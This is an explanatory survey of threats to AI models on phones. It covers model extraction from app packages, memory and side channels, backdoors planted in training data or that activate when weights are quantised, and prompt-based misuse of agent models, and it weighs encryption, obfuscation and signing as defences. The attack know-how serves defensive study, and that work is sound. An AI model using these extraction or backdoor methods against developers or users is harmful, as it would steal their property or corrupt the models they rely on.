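# Protecting AI models on phones, and the pipelines that train them, against theft, tampering and replay

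## How a model reaches a phone and who may attack it

An on-device model is a trained AI model that an app or operating system stores and runs on the user's phone rather than on a server. Phones use such models to filter spam, time battery charging, label photographs and, increasingly, hold conversations and operate other apps. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) reports 320 model files belonging to the operating system alone on one test device running iOS 26.1. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for phone models, gives the usual reasons for running models on the phone: personal data stays there, answers come without a round trip to a server, and the feature works offline.

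Developers lose control of a model when they put it on phones. A cloud provider can answer queries without handing over the model, but a developer who ships an on-device model gives every customer its architecture (the arrangement of computations) and its weights (the learned numbers used in those computations). Together these determine everything the model computes, so anyone who obtains both can run the model elsewhere, and changing either can change its answers.

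### Three properties and the tools that protect them

Confidentiality means nobody learns the model, or the data it handles, without permission. Integrity means nobody alters the model, its inputs or its code without permission. Huang and colleagues insist that both must hold for every form the model takes on the phone, including the decrypted copy in memory, not only for the file the developer shipped.

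Freshness means that a file or message is current, not an old valid one presented again. The security objectives that Huang and colleagues list also include availability (the model keeps running at a tolerable speed and battery use) and accountability (an owner can prove that a stolen model is its own), but not freshness. Freshness needs to be a separate objective because an attacker can violate it without changing any data, for example by supplying last year's model, which still has last year's flaw and a genuine signature.

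A few standard tools recur in almost every defence:

- A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one.
- A digital signature is a value that a publisher computes from a file's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder approved exactly those bytes.
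- A nonce is a random number for one use only. A server sends a new one with each request and requires it in the signed reply, so a recording of yesterday's reply fails.
- A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the phone's main operating system cannot read. Everything outside it, including the ordinary operating system, apps and accelerators, is the normal world.
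- Attestation is a signed statement by the hardware of which software is running on it. A distant server can use it to decide whether to release a secret, such as a decryption key.

Three terms describe attacks on a model's behaviour. Evasion changes an input at the time of use so that an unaltered model gives a wrong answer. Data poisoning inserts or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small mark on a traffic sign. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by modifying a finished model.

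### From training data to inference

Google's Gemma 4 E2B, a small language model for phones, illustrates the path. Training in a data centre first turns a large collection of examples into a file of weights. A developer may then fine-tune those weights by training them a little further on examples from the developer's own field. An intruder at this stage can plant bad examples or change the training code, the settings or the starting weights, which corrupts the model before it reaches a phone.

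The developer then converts the model to a file format for phones. Google's *Gemma 4* documentation, for example, describes converting weights from safetensors, a common storage format, to .litertlm, which Google's phone software can run. Other phone formats include .tflite, Apple's .mlmodel and .pte. Conversion usually involves quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 27 billion weights takes about 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, and the company PrismML fits one into 3.9 GB at 1.125 bits per weight, according to its *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026).

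Conversion causes two security problems. It produces new bytes, so a signature on the original file no longer matches the file that goes to phones. Sharif's individual Internet-Draft, a proposal without the status of a standard, therefore covers signatures on both the full-precision and the quantised weights. Rounding the weights can also activate an attack. Huang and colleagues describe a backdoor that stays dormant in the full-precision model and becomes active when standard software rounds the weights to 8-bit integers, so a developer who tests only the original would miss it.

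The publisher should then sign the result. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) sets out a format in which the publisher lists every file in the model's bundle with its hash and puts one signature on the whole list. Covering the whole bundle matters because other files also affect the model's behaviour. For example, someone who swaps the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads, can garble the model without changing its weights. NVIDIA signs each version of its models this way. Signing is needed because, as OpenSSF points out, the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that deploys it.

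Google (2025) recommends signing the model during training and verifying the signature at each later handover: when someone uploads the model to a public repository, when a developer selects it for an app, and when another team uses it as the start of further training. Google adds that the training infrastructure must be trustworthy. If an intruder alters the weights before the publisher signs them, every later check succeeds and every user gets the altered model.

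On Android, Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* lets developers deliver models with an app as "AI packs", at installation, straight afterwards or on demand. Google bars Java, Kotlin and native code from the packs, but a model file itself specifies what the phone will compute, so an attacker who alters it doesn't need to add code. A model can also be too large for a pack. *Delivering Large LLMs via Google Play AI Pack* (2026), a developer's account, reproduces the error message returned for a pack containing Gemma's E2B variant because it exceeded the maximum compressed download size of 1,500 MB.

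A developer in that position has to find another route. One is *gemma 4 E2B*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that hosts a third party's copy of the converted file so that one Android app can keep downloading it even if the original disappears. The page describes the copy as unmodified, but an app can confirm that only by comparing the copy's hash with one from Google or by checking a signature.

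Agyemang and colleagues traced three routes by which Apple's own models reach iPhones. Some models are part of the operating system and change only when it is updated. Others arrive as separately packaged variants for A/B tests, and the rest are downloaded on demand. Models in the operating system are stored on a sealed volume, a read-only area whose contents the phone verifies when it starts. On-demand downloads and files that an app fetches for itself are stored outside that volume.

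When the user opens the app, the phone loads the model into memory. If the developer encrypted the file, the software must decrypt it then. Gemma's file is 2.58 GB, according to *gemma 4 E2B it litert lm*, a copy of its model card. The software always keeps the main weights in memory. It memory-maps a further 1.12 GB of embedding parameters, which turn each unit of text into numbers, so the operating system fetches parts of them from storage as the model needs them. An integrity check at start-up may therefore cover bytes that the phone later rereads from storage, and in principle someone with enough privilege could change them in between.

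The last step is inference, or running the model, on the CPU, the graphics processor (GPU) or a dedicated neural accelerator. Google reports that Gemma 4 E2B on an S26 Ultra reads a prompt at 557 tokens (word fragments) per second on the CPU and 3,808 on the GPU. The GPU speeds up writing an answer much less, from 47 tokens per second to 52, though on an iPhone 17 Pro it more than doubles the rate, from 25 to 56. Developers therefore have good reason to use the accelerators, which the normal world usually controls. *FlexServe* (2026) proposes running language models inside a phone's TEE because the normal world's kernel, the core of the operating system, is large and prone to bugs, and an attacker who compromises it can take both the developer's weights and the user's data during inference.

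| Step | What someone could steal | What someone could alter | What someone could replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Private examples | Examples or labels | An outdated version of the dataset |
| Training | Weights and code | Code, settings, starting weights | An earlier checkpoint (a saved state of training) |
| Conversion | Full-precision weights | The converter or its settings | An older converted build |
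| Signing | The signing key | Files, before the signature | A superseded signed release |
| Delivery | The file in transit | A mirror's copy, or the app around the model | An old release offered as the latest |
| Storage | The model file | Weights, tokenizer, configuration | An old file put back over a new one |
| Loading | Decrypted weights, keys | The code that loads the model | An expired permission to unlock it |
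| Inference | Prompts, intermediate results | Inputs, memory contents | A recorded input, such as a face or voice |

### Attackers by capability

Huang and colleagues classify attackers by where they interfere. An input-level adversary controls the model's inputs but not the model itself. A model-level adversary accesses the stored model file to copy or change it. An execution-level adversary observes or disturbs the running model through its memory or side channels such as power consumption.

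Agyemang and colleagues, who study models in Core ML, Apple's software for running models on its devices, instead sort attackers by privilege. An A3 attacker is remote and can only send content. An A1 attacker is an app in the sandbox, which limits each app to its own files and approved interfaces. An A2 attacker has root, the highest level of privilege in the running operating system. Within that class, an A2a attacker cannot make the sealed volume writable. An A2b attacker also controls the boot chain, the sequence of programs that starts the phone and verifies its system software, and can lift the seal and make changes that survive a restart.

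The two schemes overlap but do not match one to one, because a single privilege can allow attacks at several points. The alignment below is an interpretation of their definitions.

| Attacker | Capability | Type in Huang and colleagues | Class in Agyemang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of inputs | Sends messages, images or other content that the model will process | Input-level | A3 |
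| Sandboxed app | Feeds inputs to system models through public interfaces; loads any model file it may read | Input-level, and model-level for reading | A1 |
| Runtime root | Reads every model file; writes outside the sealed volume | Model-level, and execution-level when it inspects running programs | A2a |
| Control of the boot chain | Also changes sealed system models and keeps the changes after a restart | Model-level and execution-level | A2b |
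| Physical attacker | Copies storage; measures power, timing or electromagnetic emissions | Model-level and execution-level | No class |
| Attacker inside the training pipeline | Changes data, code, weights or conversion before the signature | No type | Out of scope |

The privilege an attacker needs to change a model file depends on where the file is stored. Changing one of Apple's models on the sealed volume requires an A2b attacker. A Gemma file that an app downloaded for itself is in ordinary writable storage, so by the same definitions an A2a attacker could change it, unless the app checks the file.

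The physical attacker has a separate row because holding the phone allows attacks that software privilege does not. In their systematic review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) note that someone with physical access or privileged software access can copy a complete model from a device's storage. On a modern phone with encrypted storage, this generally requires the device to be unlocked. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers the model's structure from measurements taken while it runs, without reading the file.

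Neither scheme covers an attacker inside the training pipeline. Agyemang and colleagues assume that Apple's firmware and signed assets are authentic, and they exclude compromised conversion tools, interception of model downloads and malicious insiders. Huang and colleagues include a few attacks that begin with poisoned training examples, but their three types all describe interference with a deployed system. These limits are reasonable for studies of phones, but a phone that withstands every attacker in both schemes can still run a model that was compromised before it arrived.

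The two studies disagree about how serious a threat an attacker who supplies the model's inputs poses. Huang and colleagues consider control over inputs a strong and less practical assumption, since the phone's user normally decides what goes into the model. That is convincing for an app that examines a photograph of the user's own skin, but much less so for a spam filter, whose inputs come from strangers. Agyemang and colleagues call the remote adversary the weakest in capability but the most important for user-visible features. Invisible characters inserted into text messages changed how one Apple filter classified 13 of 20 test messages. Language models that read mail and operate other apps are more like the spam filter than the skin app. Huang and colleagues warn that malicious prompts or misleading content could cause such systems to perform unauthorised operations without any change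 to the model file, so their low rating of the threat from inputs probably should not extend to these systems.

### The owner as adversary and as victim

The phone's owner is the main threat to a developer who wants to keep a model's weights secret. The owner can install the app legitimately, gain root access to the phone, attach debugging tools and spend months trying to extract the weights. Huang and colleagues rate model-level attacks as often more practical than input-level ones because the attacker controls the installation. Most of a phone's defences help little here because they are designed to protect the owner from apps and outsiders. The developer also has to protect every installation, because if all customers receive the same weights, one extracted copy is enough to end their secrecy.

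In tampering, the phone's owner is usually the victim rather than the attacker. An attacker who changes the model on his own phone mostly harms himself, so he needs a way to make other people run the altered version. Huang and colleagues give the example of an app that recognises traffic signs. The attacker takes the app apart, implants a backdoor in its model and reassembles it, and the user's app later misreads a marked sign. Tsiatsikas and colleagues see a particular danger in apps from third-party stores. The owner and the developer both want to prevent such tampering, and signatures, app-store checks and sealed volumes protect them both.

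A phone's owner may also attack integrity or freshness on his own phone, with someone else as the victim. For example, a bank may rely on a model in its app to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera, and the owner may alter that model or replay a recorded video to it. The bank cannot rely on the app to report tampering, since the owner may control that report as well. It needs hardware-backed evidence that the owner cannot easily forge, which attestation is meant to provide.

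Research on defences clearly favours protecting the developer's interest in its weights. In the 61 papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues selected, about half of the defences address theft of intellectual property, compared with roughly a quarter of the attacks. Evasion and related adversarial attacks make up about a third of the attack papers, but no defence paper addresses them. The gap is narrower than these figures suggest, because the review searched only for work specific to on-device and edge models and so would have missed general defences against evasion.

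### Openly published weights

Developers openly release the weights of a growing number of phone models. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*, Google releases Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use, and its two smallest variants run on devices with 6 and 8 GB of memory. kv.by's *Alibaba представила компактную ИИ-модель MNN-Pocket-0.3B* reports that Alibaba has released a 173 MB language model under the same licence.

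PrismML's 3.9 GB model, Bonsai 27B, is near the upper limit for a phone. The company says an iPhone with 12 GB of memory leaves about 6 GB for any one app. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* reports PrismML's claims that this version writes about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max and keeps 90 percent of the original model's performance across 15 benchmarks. PrismML made these measurements itself, and the same tests showed larger losses in image understanding, instruction following and tool use.

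Encrypting such a file on the phone does not protect it, since the attacker can download it too. Use of a public model may still be legally restricted. Liquid AI lets anyone download LFM3-1.7B, which takes about 1 GB at 4 bits per weight, but its licence excludes commercial use by companies with annual revenue of $10 million or more, as ASCII.jp's *スマホで動くローカルAIが進化、ツール操作で大型モデル超えも Liquid AI「LFM3」発表* reports.

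Confidentiality still matters when a model's weights are public, as Gemma's are. A developer who fine-tunes Gemma on private records has new weights that are worth stealing and may reveal something about the records. The user's prompts are also private, whichever model processes them.

Integrity is harder to protect when a model is open. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor in a secret model must first extract it, often in a compressed form that is hard to modify. With an open model, the attacker starts with the full-precision original and the publisher's own conversion tools, and can adjust the altered copy until it behaves normally on everything except the trigger. The attacker must then get people to download it, and apps do use unofficial sources, such as the Gemma mirror on Hugging Face. A hash protects the user only if it comes from somewhere the attacker does not control, because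 whoever replaces a file on a mirror can also replace the hash listed beside it.

Freshness is a problem for open models too, because their publishers issue new versions quickly and the old files stay in circulation. PrismML announced the first Bonsai 27B on 14 July 2026. By 24 November it had released Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B, a 5.9 GB version with better scores on agent tasks than its predecessor, according to Head Topics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される* (2026). If a publisher signs every release and later finds a flaw in an early one, the flawed file still matches its hash and still has a valid signature. An app that checks only the hash and signature will accept that file from anyone who offers it as the latest version, so the app also needs a recent, signed statement of which version is current.

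## How models are copied off phones

Model extraction means obtaining a model's weights, or a working imitation of the model, without permission. On a phone, an attacker can copy the model from the app's files or from memory, infer it from physical traces such as power use, or train an imitation on its answers. Copying from files or memory can yield the exact weights. The other two methods require less access to the model but generally yield a less complete copy.

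### Finding model files in an app package

Stores distribute an Android app as a package that anyone can download and unpack, so an attacker can take a model from it without root access and without running the app. The model is also easy to recognise, because most developers use a standard inference engine, a library that reads a model file and runs it, and each engine uses a known file format. If the developer has not encrypted the file, the attacker gets the architecture and the weights exactly as the phone uses them.

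In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured how often developers leave models unencrypted, using 46,753 Android apps, 12,711 from Google Play and the rest from two Chinese stores. Their scanner looked for known inference engines and likely model files, then measured each file's entropy, or how random its bytes look. Encrypted data look almost perfectly random, so the scanner classed a file as encrypted at about 7.99 bits of entropy per byte, out of a possible 8. Of the 1,468 apps that contained models, 602 (41 percent) did not encrypt them. On Google Play, 26 percent of the apps with models used encryption, compared with 66 percent in the larger Chinese store. In a test on 219 known machine-learning apps, the scanner missed 30, which used uncommon engines.

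A later study covers more apps. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, ran the same scanner on about 210,000 Android apps from 2020 to 2023. They recovered about 16,500 model files, but many apps contained the same model, and only about 3,000 files were distinct. The share without protection depends heavily on whether one counts apps, files or distinct models:

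| Study | Unit counted | Number | Unencrypted or readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Apps with models | 1,468 | 41% |
| Sun and colleagues | Model files | 6,522 | 65% |
| Nayan and colleagues | Model files | About 16,500 | 49% |
| Nayan and colleagues | Distinct models | About 3,000 | 34% |

The 65 percent comes from dividing the 4,254 unprotected files that Sun and colleagues report by their total. They print 77 percent, which does not match their counts. The studies sampled different mixes of stores, so the drop from 65 to 49 percent does not show that protection improved. Nayan and colleagues report that the readable share rose during the period they studied. Both studies also count any public models that developers had no reason to hide, so the figures probably overstate how many secrets are exposed.

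These surveys are several years old, but some prominent software still contains unencrypted models. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) found one in a Google service that detects nude images on Android phones.

Searching the package fails if the developer encrypted the model or if the app downloads it after installation. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that included an inference engine but no model, which suggests those apps download one later. A readable file may also be hard to use, because the attacker has to work out what its inputs and outputs mean. One malware scanner left its model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand app features that the model takes as input. The researchers recovered that list by watching the app decrypt it.

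### Decompiling models built into machine code

A developer can avoid shipping a standard model file by using a deep-learning compiler, which turns the model into machine code for a particular processor. The attacker then needs a decompiler to rebuild the model from that code.

*NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) recovers a model from its compiled program in three stages. It first identifies the operation each function performs, such as a convolution (a filter passed across an image). It then recovers that operation's settings, such as how far the filter moves at each step. Finally, it runs the program and monitors memory to find out how the functions connect and which weights they use. Almost any input of the right shape works, because the program runs through the whole network each time. A large language model helps with the first two stages by interpreting the decompiled code.

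Li and colleagues tested 96 compiled programs made from 12 common models. They rebuilt all 88 non-quantised programs almost identically, after correcting some errors. From the eight quantised programs, they recovered models that behaved similarly, with an average top-1 accuracy of 72 percent, counting only each model's first-ranked answer. Developers commonly quantise models for phones, so the weaker result is probably more relevant. The tests used well-known research models, and an unusual design might be harder to rebuild.

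Compilation protects models less than it did a few years ago. Of the earlier decompilers that Li and colleagues reviewed, only one coped with compiler optimisations, and it worked only for x86 processors, which are common in PCs but rare in phones. None handled quantised models.

### Capturing the decrypted model in memory

The app has to decrypt an encrypted model before running it, so an attacker can copy the weights from the app's memory on his own phone. To do this, he needs privileged access to the phone, some knowledge of how the engine arranges models in memory, and a way to make the app use the model. If he succeeds, he gets the same weights as in an unencrypted file.

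Sun and colleagues tried this on 82 apps that their scanner had classed as encrypted. They managed to trigger the machine-learning feature in 29 and extracted models from 18. They report a success rate of 66 percent, but 18 is 62 percent of 29 and 22 percent of all 82 apps. The often-quoted claim that two-thirds of protected apps leak their models therefore applies only to apps whose models the researchers could get to run. The extractions could still affect many more than those 18 apps, because 347 apps in the collection used the same models with the same protection.

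Extra layers of encryption did not protect one lending app, which encrypted each model, packed the models into an archive and encrypted the archive too. The researchers still found the decrypted models in memory. Most of the apps they broke also kept the decrypted copy in memory until the app released that memory, and did not erase the copy first.

Nayan and colleagues had much less success with the same tool. They found only 27 distinct encrypted models in formats the tool supports, tried ten chosen at random, and recovered no complete, usable model. Some apps resisted the monitoring software or never ran their models. Others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country. These obstacles slow down anyone collecting models from many apps, but they offer little protection against someone who wants one bank's model and already has an account there.

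Nayan and colleagues conclude that memory extraction is hard to do at scale, but Ren and colleagues' tool DeMistify casts some doubt on that. According to Huang and colleagues, the tool isolates an app's model-related code, then intervenes in the running app to extract and reuse the model. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that it succeeded on 1,250 of 1,511 apps, or 82.73 percent, while Li and colleagues cite the same percentage as a share of models, not apps. Either way, the figure measures successful reuse rather than how often the tool defeated encryption, so it is not directly comparable with the 18 out of 29.

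Memory capture fails if the decrypted weights never enter memory that the attacker can read, which is the purpose of running a model in a TEE. Memory capture is also harder when developers use their own encryption and inference engines, so Huang and colleagues consider model theft far from trivial even though the files are on the phone. Some companies could only make theft harder. When Sun and colleagues contacted 12 vendors about exposed models, five replied, and one said it was waiting for hardware support to encrypt its models securely.

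### Inferring a model from power, cache and electromagnetic traces

Side-channel attacks matter most when a TEE or another barrier hides the weights. They work because computations differ in how long they take, how much power they draw and how they use memory.

Huang and colleagues describe a power attack by Liu and Wang, who ran openly available models while recording the phone's power use. They trained a predictor to match the recordings to architectures, then applied it to recordings of a model they had not seen. This required a power monitor but no malicious code on the phone. DeepCache, a separate attack, uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that several programs share. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, lets the model run, and times how long the data takes to read back. Slow reads show which entries the model displaced, and the pattern reveals the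 types and sizes of the model's operations.

An attacker who recovers only a model's architecture still has to train weights for it. Of the 14 side-channel attacks that Nayan and colleagues list, eight target the weights or the whole model. One of these, the Hermes attack, recovers a complete model by reading the traffic between a computer's processor and its graphics card. On a phone, the main processor and graphics processor normally share a chip, so the attack does not apply directly.

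Few people have independently confirmed these attacks. Nayan and colleagues gave two graduate students up to a week to make each published project work. The students reproduced 8 of 25 extraction attacks of all kinds, but only 2 of the 14 side-channel attacks, by a count of the paper's results table. The main obstacle was missing code. Researchers had released code for 10 of the 25, including three side-channel attacks, and most of those 10 worked. The other 15 remain unconfirmed, but they did not fail a test.

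The two reproduced side-channel attacks did not work on models from real apps. One could not process the recordings it needed, and the other supported only four outdated types of hardware. By contrast, the package scanner worked on the whole collection of 210,000 apps.

Side-channel attacks also fail when the attacker cannot get close enough to measure. Many require a program that shares memory or a cache with the model. Nayan and colleagues add that an attacker has to store or send large recordings, which could expose him. This risk is serious when he targets someone else's phone, but it doesn't matter when he studies his own.

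### Training an imitation from the model's answers

An attacker can also copy a model's behaviour if he can only submit inputs and read outputs. He records the model's answers to many inputs, then trains a substitute model to give the same answers. Nayan and colleagues cite evidence that this can work even if the model returns just a label, such as "cat", without a probability. The substitute has different weights, and often a different architecture, but behaves much like the original.

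Training a substitute model typically takes thousands of queries. A cloud provider can charge for each query or block a suspicious customer, but it can do neither when the model runs offline on a phone. Nayan and colleagues doubt that these attacks are practical on small devices, because around 10,000 queries would noticeably increase power use and might alert a defender. That objection is weak when the attacker owns the phone and can leave it plugged in.

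The quality of the imitation is a bigger limit. The attacker needs inputs that resemble the model's intended inputs, and researchers have mostly tested these attacks on standard sets of small images. Nayan and colleagues reproduced one toolkit's results on such data, with accuracies of 92 to 94 percent. They found only eight models from real apps in the format the toolkit accepts, and could load none of them.

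A developer can also program the model to give misleading answers to unusual inputs. In one experiment, this cut the accuracy of the attacker's copy to 14.3 percent. But an honest user with an unusual photograph may also get a wrong answer.

### Exact copies and working imitations

If the developer quantised the model, even an exact copy from a file or from memory does not contain the original full-precision weights. A common method stores each weight *w* as an integer *q* = round(*w*/*s* + *z*), where *s* is a scale and *z* an offset. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model file contains both *s* and *z*. The attacker can therefore calculate *w* ≈ *s*(*q* − *z*). For example, with a scale of 0.02 and an offset of 0, a weight of 0.137 is stored as 7 and recovered as 0.14.

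An imitation's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct, is different from its agreement, the share that match the original's. Suppose the original and the imitation each label 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, an accuracy of 90 percent. If they give the same wrong labels to the same 100 images, they agree on all 1,000. If the imitation's 100 mistakes all fall on other images, the two disagree on 200 and agree on only 80 percent.

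Zhou and colleagues converted a plant-disease classifier to another format, and both versions scored 93.20 percent accuracy. Those scores do not show how often the two versions give the same answer, because they are compatible with any agreement from 86.4 to 100 percent. A separate test suggests that agreement for the researchers' conversions was close to the top of such ranges. They fed random inputs to the models in their collection, and in most cases the original's and the copy's outputs differed by less than a thousandth of the output range.

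The measure that matters depends on what the thief wants. A competitor who needs a plant-disease classifier cares about accuracy and can accept a copy that makes different mistakes from the original. Someone who wants to find inputs that fool the original needs a copy that closely agrees with it, especially on unusual inputs, where the two are most likely to differ.

### What a stolen model makes possible

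The simplest use of a copied model is to run it without paying. Sun and colleagues found that more than 81 percent of the apps they studied contained models that an attacker could use directly. They report that one company charges $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence, which lets an app run the model on any number of devices. The company cannot count those devices, so it has difficulty noticing unlicensed use. The researchers found 60 cases in which different app companies used the same licence, including one in which 12 companies shared it. They see this as a sign of probable misuse, though some of the sharing may have been authorised.

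They also estimate that a thief saves about $772,000 in development costs. Of that, $725,000 is a year's salary for five engineers, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the thief would otherwise have built the model from scratch. Someone who could start from a free, openly published model would save much less.

An attacker may instead want to learn the business rules in a model. *SODA* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose app uses a model to choose credit card offers. A customer could vary the details he enters until he learned which offers exist and which details produce the best one. He would not need to copy the model, although access to its file would show him which details it uses.

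They tested the idea on two public datasets, one of phone-sensor readings from six physical activities and one of handwritten digits. With 100 random queries, they recovered all six activities and about 90 percent of the digit classes from neural networks. From random forests, which combine many decision trees, they recovered 66 percent of the activities and 30 percent of the digit classes. In a second test, small random changes to an input almost never changed the model's answer, which would let users disguise their inputs and still get the results they wanted.

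These experiments show that an attacker can map a model's possible outputs with a few queries, but the outputs here were only the ten digits, which are not a trade secret. A bank's model might have many rare offers that random queries would miss. Atrey and colleagues also propose a detector that recognised such probing with 89 percent accuracy in under 50 queries. They assume that the attacker cannot inspect the app's memory, but Sun and colleagues did inspect it in their attacks.

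A stolen model also helps an attacker prepare evasion inputs. The most efficient methods use gradients, which measure how the model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. Phone formats usually support only the forward calculation from input to answer, which once looked like a partial safeguard, but Zhou and colleagues built a system called REOM that converts phone models back into a form that yields gradients. Of 244 models from Google Play apps, existing tools could convert only 16, while REOM converted 226, or 92.6 percent. All 18 failures involved custom or obsolete operations that REOM could not match to an equivalent, so a developer's non-standard design can obstruct this conversion as well as the theft itself. Evasion attacks that used the gradients succeeded far more often than attacks prepared on a similar model.

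Stealing a model is more dangerous when several apps share it. Sun and colleagues found 872 apps with liveness detection, which checks that a real person is in front of the camera. Some lenders use it to verify applicants. One encrypted liveness model appeared in 81 apps. An attacker who extracts it from the least protected app can use it to prepare inputs to attack the other 80.

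## Encryption, obfuscation and watermarks in software

A developer can try to stop such copying with software alone, by encrypting the model file, disguising its contents or making the model work only inside one app. They can also watermark the model, which may help to prove theft afterwards but doesn't prevent it. All these measures have to work on a phone that the attacker may control.

### Encrypting the model file

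*A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* (2018) found no machine-learning framework that helped developers encrypt their models, so they had to build the encryption themselves. Since then, Apple has added encryption for Core ML models, and Samsung has added it to its Knox security platform. Samsung argues in *Knox ML Model Protection* that developers have difficulty protecting models without help from the operating system.

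Model encryption generally works in four steps:

1. Key creation. The developer generates a random secret key and encrypts the model file with it before release.
2. Delivery. The phone receives the encrypted file with the app or in a later download. The key should come separately, from a server that checks which app is asking. If the developer hides the key in the app's code instead, anyone who unpacks the app can search for it.
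3. Storage. The phone puts the key in its key store, a system service that protects secrets with another key held in hardware. Someone who copies the phone's files to a different device then gets neither a readable model nor a usable key.
4. Decryption at load. When the app opens the model, the phone retrieves the key, decrypts the file and passes the result to the inference engine.

An operating system can handle the last two steps itself, which keeps the key out of the app's code.

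Encryption stops protecting a model when the phone runs it, because ordinary inference software needs a decrypted copy in memory. The capture tools described earlier can read that copy without the key. Giving each phone its own key helps little, because every phone decrypts the file to the same weights.

*THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well encryption protects models in real apps. From 63,121 Google Play apps, the researchers selected 403 that contained models in TFLite, Google's phone format. These apps held 1,345 readable models and only 21 encrypted ones. Sun and colleagues' memory-capture tool recovered a third of the 21. An improved version recovered 19 because it also monitored the app's calls to the model and used them to fill in missing descriptions of the inputs and outputs. Extracting an encrypted skin-cancer model took about a minute. The sample is small,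 and the researchers searched for files with TFLite's usual names, so they may have missed models that developers had hidden better.

### Disguising the model's contents

Obfuscation makes a model hard to understand without encrypting it. In its simplest form, the developer deletes layer names and other meaningful text, which *A First Look at Deep Learning Apps on Smartphones* rates as shallow protection. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, go further with a tool that makes five changes:

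- It gives every layer a random name, so that a convolution labelled "Conv2D" becomes, for example, "Tozwyu".
- It moves the weights out of the model file and into the app's inference library.
- It writes false output sizes into the file.
- It adds false connections between layers.
- It adds decoy layers that contribute nothing to the answer.

The tool then rebuilds the inference library with the right code for each random name. The new library ignores the false information, so the model's answers stay the same. Zhou and colleagues tested ten models, two of them from real apps, and the outputs did not change on any of 1,000 random inputs. On a workstation, inference took about 1 percent longer and average memory use rose about 20 percent, from 62.2 to 74.8 MB. The model files shrank but the library grew by more, which added between 3 and 60 MB per model.

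The false connections and decoys are meant to stop an attacker from recognising which public model the developer started from. With 30 of each, the average similarity between the disguised and original structures fell to 0.67, where 1 means identical. For the largest model it fell only to 0.92, so large models need more decoys.

This disguise defeats tools that read the model file, but the true values must reappear when the model runs. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that monitors the running app. The file must still give each layer a name, however meaningless, because the library uses it to find the right code. The attack follows the name to that code and records the weights as the code loads them. To find decoy layers, it makes one layer at a time pass its input through unchanged. If the model's output stays the same, that layer is a decoy. The attack then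 works out what each remaining layer does from its inputs, outputs and weights. It recovered 98.76 percent of the weights and took 5 to 20 minutes per model.

Cryptographic methods could in principle hide the weights even during the calculation, but Zhou and colleagues consider them too slow for phones. Their own defence, DynaMO, borrows the idea in a much simpler form. It multiplies one layer's weights by a random factor *a* and divides a later layer's weights by the same factor. For two layers with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂ and an input *x*:

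(*W*₂/*a*)(*aW*₁*x*) = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

If the trained weights are 2 and 3 and *a* is 0.5, the app stores 1 and 6. Either pair multiplies the input by 6. An attacker who watches the app sees the weights the phone uses, but not the trained ones.

Many networks put a function between layers that replaces negative values with 0 and caps large ones, often at 6. Multiplying by a factor above 1 would push some values over the cap too early, so DynaMO picks a factor *a* between 0 and 1. It then adds a layer that reverses the scaling and applies the cap again. The model now needs the added layers to produce the right answer, so the attack can no longer find them by bypassing each layer and checking whether the answer changes.

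Against DynaMO, the same attack recovered 52.52 percent of the weights on average and identified almost none of the added layers. Memory use rose 28.1 percent, from 58.4 MB for the original models to 74.8 MB. Most of that increase comes from ModelObfuscator's changes, which DynaMO includes. Inference on a Xiaomi phone took about 1 percent longer, but the timing test used 20 added layers and the security test used 30.

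The drop to 52.52 percent probably overstates how well DynaMO prevents theft. Zhou and colleagues count a weight as recovered only if it matches the trained value, but in the example above, 1 and 6 work just as well as 2 and 3. An attacker who copies every layer, including the added ones, should therefore have a working model, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this. The scaling is also easier to undo if the developer fine-tuned a public model, because the attacker can compare the observed weights with the public ones and look for a nearly constant ratio.

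Every form of obfuscation has a similar limit, because the app must still contain a complete procedure for turning each input into the right answer. A thief who only wants to use that procedure may not need to understand it.

*Model-less Is the Best Model* (2024) proposes removing the model file. Its tool, CustomDLCoder, translates a model into ordinary program code, such as C++, so that developers can apply established software protections. The program or its data must still contain the weights. Li and colleagues' decompiler has rebuilt models from the output of deep-learning compilers, though that output may differ from CustomDLCoder's code.

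### Tying a model to one app

Hua, Li and Wang, in *MMGuard*, alter a model so that it works only with a key from its own app. The developer supplies a secret, and the tool hashes it. The hash is the starting value for a pseudorandom generator, which always produces the same sequence of numbers from the same start. The tool arranges that sequence into a key *K* with the same dimensions as the weights *W* of a chosen layer, and stores *W* − *K* in the model file. Each time the app uses the model, it regenerates *K* and supplies it as an extra input, and the model adds it back:

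(*W* − *K*) + *K* = *W*

Without the right key, the model still runs but gives poor answers. In the researchers' example, a stolen copy labeled a table and chairs as a purse.

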